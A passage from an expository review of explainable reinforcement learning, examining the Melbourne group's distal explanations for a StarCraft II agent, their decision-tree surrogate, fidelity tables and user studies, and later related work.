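The researchers sorted the contents under nine labels. People most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of its situation, such as how many barracks it had. References to something the agent would do later were the third most common. One participant wrote that the AI would want barracks so that it could train soldiers for attacks.

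Madumal and colleagues took this as evidence that people think in opportunity chains, an idea from the psychologists Denis Hilton and John McClure. In an opportunity chain, A enables B and B causes C. For example, water from a storm enables ice to form, and the ice causes somebody to slip. The evidence is suggestive, but the label covered any reference to a future action, even if the writer didn't think the current action made it possible. StarCraft II may also have encouraged such answers, since players spend much of the game preparing for later moves.

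The Melbourne group uses "distal action" to mean the later action that depends most on what the agent is doing now. For example, training marines is the distal action for building barracks, because the agent cannot train any until it has barracks. Psychologists usually use "distal" differently, for causes that lie far back in the past.

### A tree, a causal graph and a forecast

The group represented the agent's choices with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests on the state that ends in an action. While the agent trains, the system stores each state with the action the agent took. The tree then learns to predict the action from the state. It serves as a surrogate policy, a simple, readable model that imitates the agent's actual policy.

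A large tree would produce long explanations, so the group allowed only as many end points, or leaves, as the agent has actions. In StarCraft II this means at most four leaves and three tests. The limit doesn't guarantee a leaf for every action. If one action took up two leaves, another would have none, and the tree could never predict it.

The tree shows which variables a choice depended on, but not what the action was for, so the method still needs the hand-drawn causal graph. To answer "why?", the method collects the variables tested on the path to the chosen leaf, keeps those that are also on the action's causal chain, and then adds the goal.

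Suppose the agent builds a supply depot because it has five or fewer ally units and more than two barracks. Ally units lie on the causal chain from depots but barracks do not, so by this rule the explanation would include ally units and omit barracks. This keeps the explanation focused on the purpose of a depot, but it can omit a variable that the choice depended on.

The method answers "why not?" questions by looking for a small change that would have led to a different action. Suppose the agent in this example has three barracks, and the user asks why it did not build more. The method starts with the test nearest the leaf, which checks whether there are more than two barracks. It lowers the number from 3 to 1.99, just below the threshold, and runs the tree again, and the result is now to build barracks. The number of barracks also lies on the causal chain for that action, so the explanation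 contrasts 3 with 1.99 and adds the goal. This means the agent would have built barracks if it had two or fewer.

This is more informative than the action influence model's answer, which assumed the best conditions for building barracks, whether or not the agent's choice depended on them. However, changing one variable switches the tree's output to the action on the other side of that variable's test, which may not be the action the user asked about.

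The last part is a recurrent neural network, a kind of network that processes sequences. It has one hidden layer of 10 units and uses the agent's recent states and actions to predict the distal action and the expected total reward. The group trained it on stretches of play that ended with the last action in a causal chain, which in StarCraft II is always an attack. The explanation includes the predicted action only if it belongs to the current action's causal chain.

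If the agent trains a marine and the user asks why it did not build barracks, the explanation from the action influence model gives only the gain in ally units and the goal of destroying more units and buildings. The distal explanation has the same goal, but its reason is that the number of ally units is below the optimal number, so it is more desirable to train a marine "to enable the action attack". The word "optimal" may mislead users, because the paper takes the value used for contrast from the point where the tree switches actions, which need not be the best number of units to have.

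The word "enable" is also stronger than the network can support. The network learns which action tends to come next, but one action can regularly follow another without depending on it. The causal graph gives some protection against this mistake, but only if its designer drew it correctly. The network may be unnecessary in the StarCraft II graph, where the arrows leading out of ally units are already labelled "attack". A forecast would be more useful in a graph where several actions could come next.

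### How closely the tree follows the agent

The group tested the tree by having it predict the agent's next action in 100 episodes after training. They used the same six environments as for the action influence model.

| Environment | Best structural equations | Tree with limited leaves | Unlimited tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 94.7% | 97.4% | 86.0% |
| CartPole | 86.0% | 96.8% | 97.1% |
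| MountainCar | 69.7% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Taxi | 74.2% | 82.4% | 86.2% |
| LunarLander | 72.1% | 72.8% | 72.9% |
| BipedalWalker | 56.9% | 68.0% | 69.3% |

The small tree was more accurate than the best structural equations in every environment, by 19 percentage points in MountainCar but by less than one in LunarLander. This is unsurprising, because the group trained the tree to predict actions and the equations to predict variables. The tree contains no causal information, so these gains don't show that the new method models causes better. The table also has no test of the recurrent network.

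Allowing more leaves usually made little difference, but in StarCraft II it reduced accuracy by 11 points. The larger tree had probably learned accidental patterns in its training data.

Fidelity is the extent to which a surrogate agrees with the real policy. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) defines it as the percentage of states in which both choose the same action. The Melbourne group's accuracy figures measure much the same thing. In LunarLander, the tree disagreed with the agent more than a quarter of the time. In those cases, an explanation based on the tree would give reasons for an action the agent did not take.

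Even if the tree matched the agent's actions perfectly, it would not show how the agent reaches its decisions. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) trained several policies on the same expert data and verified that they behaved identically despite differing internally. An accurate tree can therefore show a user when the agent attacks, which is often what the user wants to know, but not what the agent's neural network computes. The new method thus only partly answers the group's objection to the old one.

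"Why not?" questions are harder for a surrogate because they concern a situation the agent was not in. The tree may match the agent in the states it usually visits and still be wrong about the altered one. The method relies on the tree anyway, although it could give the agent the altered state and see whether the agent's choice changes too.

### The study with 90 people

The group tested the explanations on 90 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. It excluded another 16 for failing quality checks. The participants knew little about StarCraft II, rating their experience 1.47 out of 5 on average.

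They saw three scenarios built with the game's software. The adversarial scenario was the four-action game from the 120-person study. In the rescue scenario, the agent had to find a missing unit and fly it back to base while avoiding or destroying enemies. In the collaborative scenario, the agent and the participant each controlled part of a map and had to construct a series of buildings that led to an "elite" unit, which the participant then took to a base.

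Every participant went through all three scenarios, one without explanations, one with causal explanations from the action influence model and one with distal explanations. The pairing of scenario and explanation varied between participants, with 30 people seeing each combination. In each scenario, participants watched four clips and could ask as many "why?" and "why not?" questions as they wanted. They then watched four new clips and predicted the next action. They could choose one of three actions or "I don't know", so a person who guessed an action would be right about a third of the time.

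| Scenario | No explanations | Causal | Distal | p-value, distal and none | p-value, distal and causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 38% | 53% | 60% | <0.001 | 0.325 |
| Rescue | 62% | 71% | 80% | 0.010 | 0.221 |
| Collaborative | 46% | 50% | 81% | <0.001 | <0.001 |

The percentages are the share of answers that were correct. The paper gives both 50% and 53% for causal explanations in the adversarial scenario, but 53% matches its count of 64 correct answers out of 120.

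People did better with distal explanations than with no explanations in every scenario. They did significantly better with distal explanations than with causal ones only in the collaborative scenario. The differences in the other two scenarios may be real, but the study was too small to tell.

The p-values in the table come from t-tests, which the researchers ran as a check. Their main test seems to treat each person's four predictions as independent, since the published results match a calculation with 120 separate answers per group. Only 30 people in each group gave those answers, and somebody who misunderstands the agent is likely to get several predictions wrong. The main test therefore probably overstates the certainty of the results.

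The t-tests led to the same conclusions about distal explanations. However, the group made nine comparisons, which increases the chance of a false positive. With a strict correction, the rescue result would no longer be significant in the t-tests, but the other significant results in the table would still be.

The study only partly replicated the group's earlier finding that causal explanations help people predict the agent, even in the same game. Causal explanations improved predictions significantly only in the adversarial scenario, and only on the main test (p = 0.019). The t-test gave p = 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

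The large gain in the collaborative scenario is difficult to interpret because participants there answered a different question, about what they themselves would do next to help the agent. This is useful to test, but a person can know the right next step without understanding why the agent acts as it does. An explanation that names the next action may have taught participants the order of the buildings.

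That could also explain why the gain was much smaller elsewhere. Madumal and colleagues acknowledge that common sense may have helped people in the rescue and adversarial scenarios. Common sense would be less useful for an unfamiliar building sequence. They do not claim to know why distal explanations worked so well for collaboration, and they call for further research.

Distal explanations differed from causal ones both in naming a later action and in drawing their reasons from the decision tree instead of the structural equations. No group in the study received explanations with only one of these changes, so it's unclear from the study whether naming the later action caused the difference in results.

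The ratings followed a similar pattern. The group compared how often participants gave an explanation the top mark of 5. In the collaborative scenario, distal explanations did significantly better on all four scales.

| Scale | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 20% | 40% |
| Sufficient detail | 18% | 41% |
| Satisfying | 23% | 42% |
| Understanding | 19% | 42% |

In the adversarial scenario, distal explanations rated significantly higher only for sufficient detail (56% against 40%). In the rescue scenario, no differences were significant, and causal explanations received slightly more top marks on three of the four scales. People in that scenario predicted the agent better with distal explanations but did not find them more satisfying.

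### Later studies of explanations

Milani, Moll and colleagues (2023) extended the method in *A Bayesian Network Approach to Explainable Reinforcement Learning with Distal Information*. They learned the graph from data, with a few added assumptions, such as that each variable influences its own next value. Their explanations also compare the expected results of the chosen and rejected actions. In Taxi, where the agent picks up and drops off a passenger, one explanation gives an expected final return of 3.75 for driving west and 0.73 for driving south.

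Their model predicted the agent's action 99.4% of the time in Taxi, better than either of the Melbourne trees. It was slightly less accurate than both trees in MountainCar, at 85.9%, and much less accurate in CartPole, at 76.7%. In the paper's own comparison, the model is ahead in MountainCar, with 93.0%, but that average includes its predictions of the car's position and velocity. The model requires sorting continuous measurements, such as speed, into a few categories, which loses detail.

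Thirty students then rated explanations of the Taxi agent on seven scales. For the "why?" question, Milani and colleagues found no significant difference on any scale between the Melbourne group's distal explanations and the older relevant-variable ones. Milani and colleagues' own explanations scored significantly higher than the distal ones on all seven. For "why not?", their explanations scored significantly higher on three scales, and the students split evenly over whether these or the distal explanations were easier to understand.

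This is weak evidence against distal explanations. The students rated the explanations but did not predict what the agent would do. The researchers also had to write the distal explanations themselves, using a graph they had made for Taxi. In that environment, the next important action is always to pick up the passenger or drop them off, so people could mostly guess it without being told.

Other work supports explaining what the agent expects to happen. Towers (2025), in *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making*, modified agents to output the reward they expect at each of a set number of future steps. A language model can then summarise these predictions for people without technical knowledge. In a survey, 100 people used different kinds of explanation to identify the goal of an agent playing Ms Pacman. They preferred explanations about the future,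 and identified the goal significantly more often with them than with the alternatives.

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) tested a visual answer to "why not?". Their agents are model-based, meaning they learn to predict how the world changes after each action. The researchers added a second model that works backwards from an action the user wanted and the state it would lead to. It generates a picture of what the world should have looked like beforehand for the agent to take that action.

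In their study, 70 people watched agents fail to make coffee in a simple video game with invented recipes. The researchers had caused each failure by moving, blocking or removing an object. All participants saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw the generated pictures. Participants identified what had gone wrong by choosing one of 16 combinations of an object and a description of what had happened to it.

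People who saw the pictures gave the correct answer 65% of the time, compared with 27% for the others. Each person gave only one answer per scenario, and the difference was significant in all four scenarios. People who saw the pictures also reported more satisfaction, more trust and less mental effort, and they took about as long as the others.

The benefit was large, but the task suited the explanation. Singh and colleagues trained the agents to depend on one fixed layout so that they would fail when something changed. A picture of what the agent expected could then show the missing object in its usual place, so participants could find the problem by comparing two images. The study did not test whether participants could predict the agent's next action, and no group received a different kind of explanation. It shows that people can use such pictures to diagnose a failure, but not that the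 pictures work better than causal or distal explanations.
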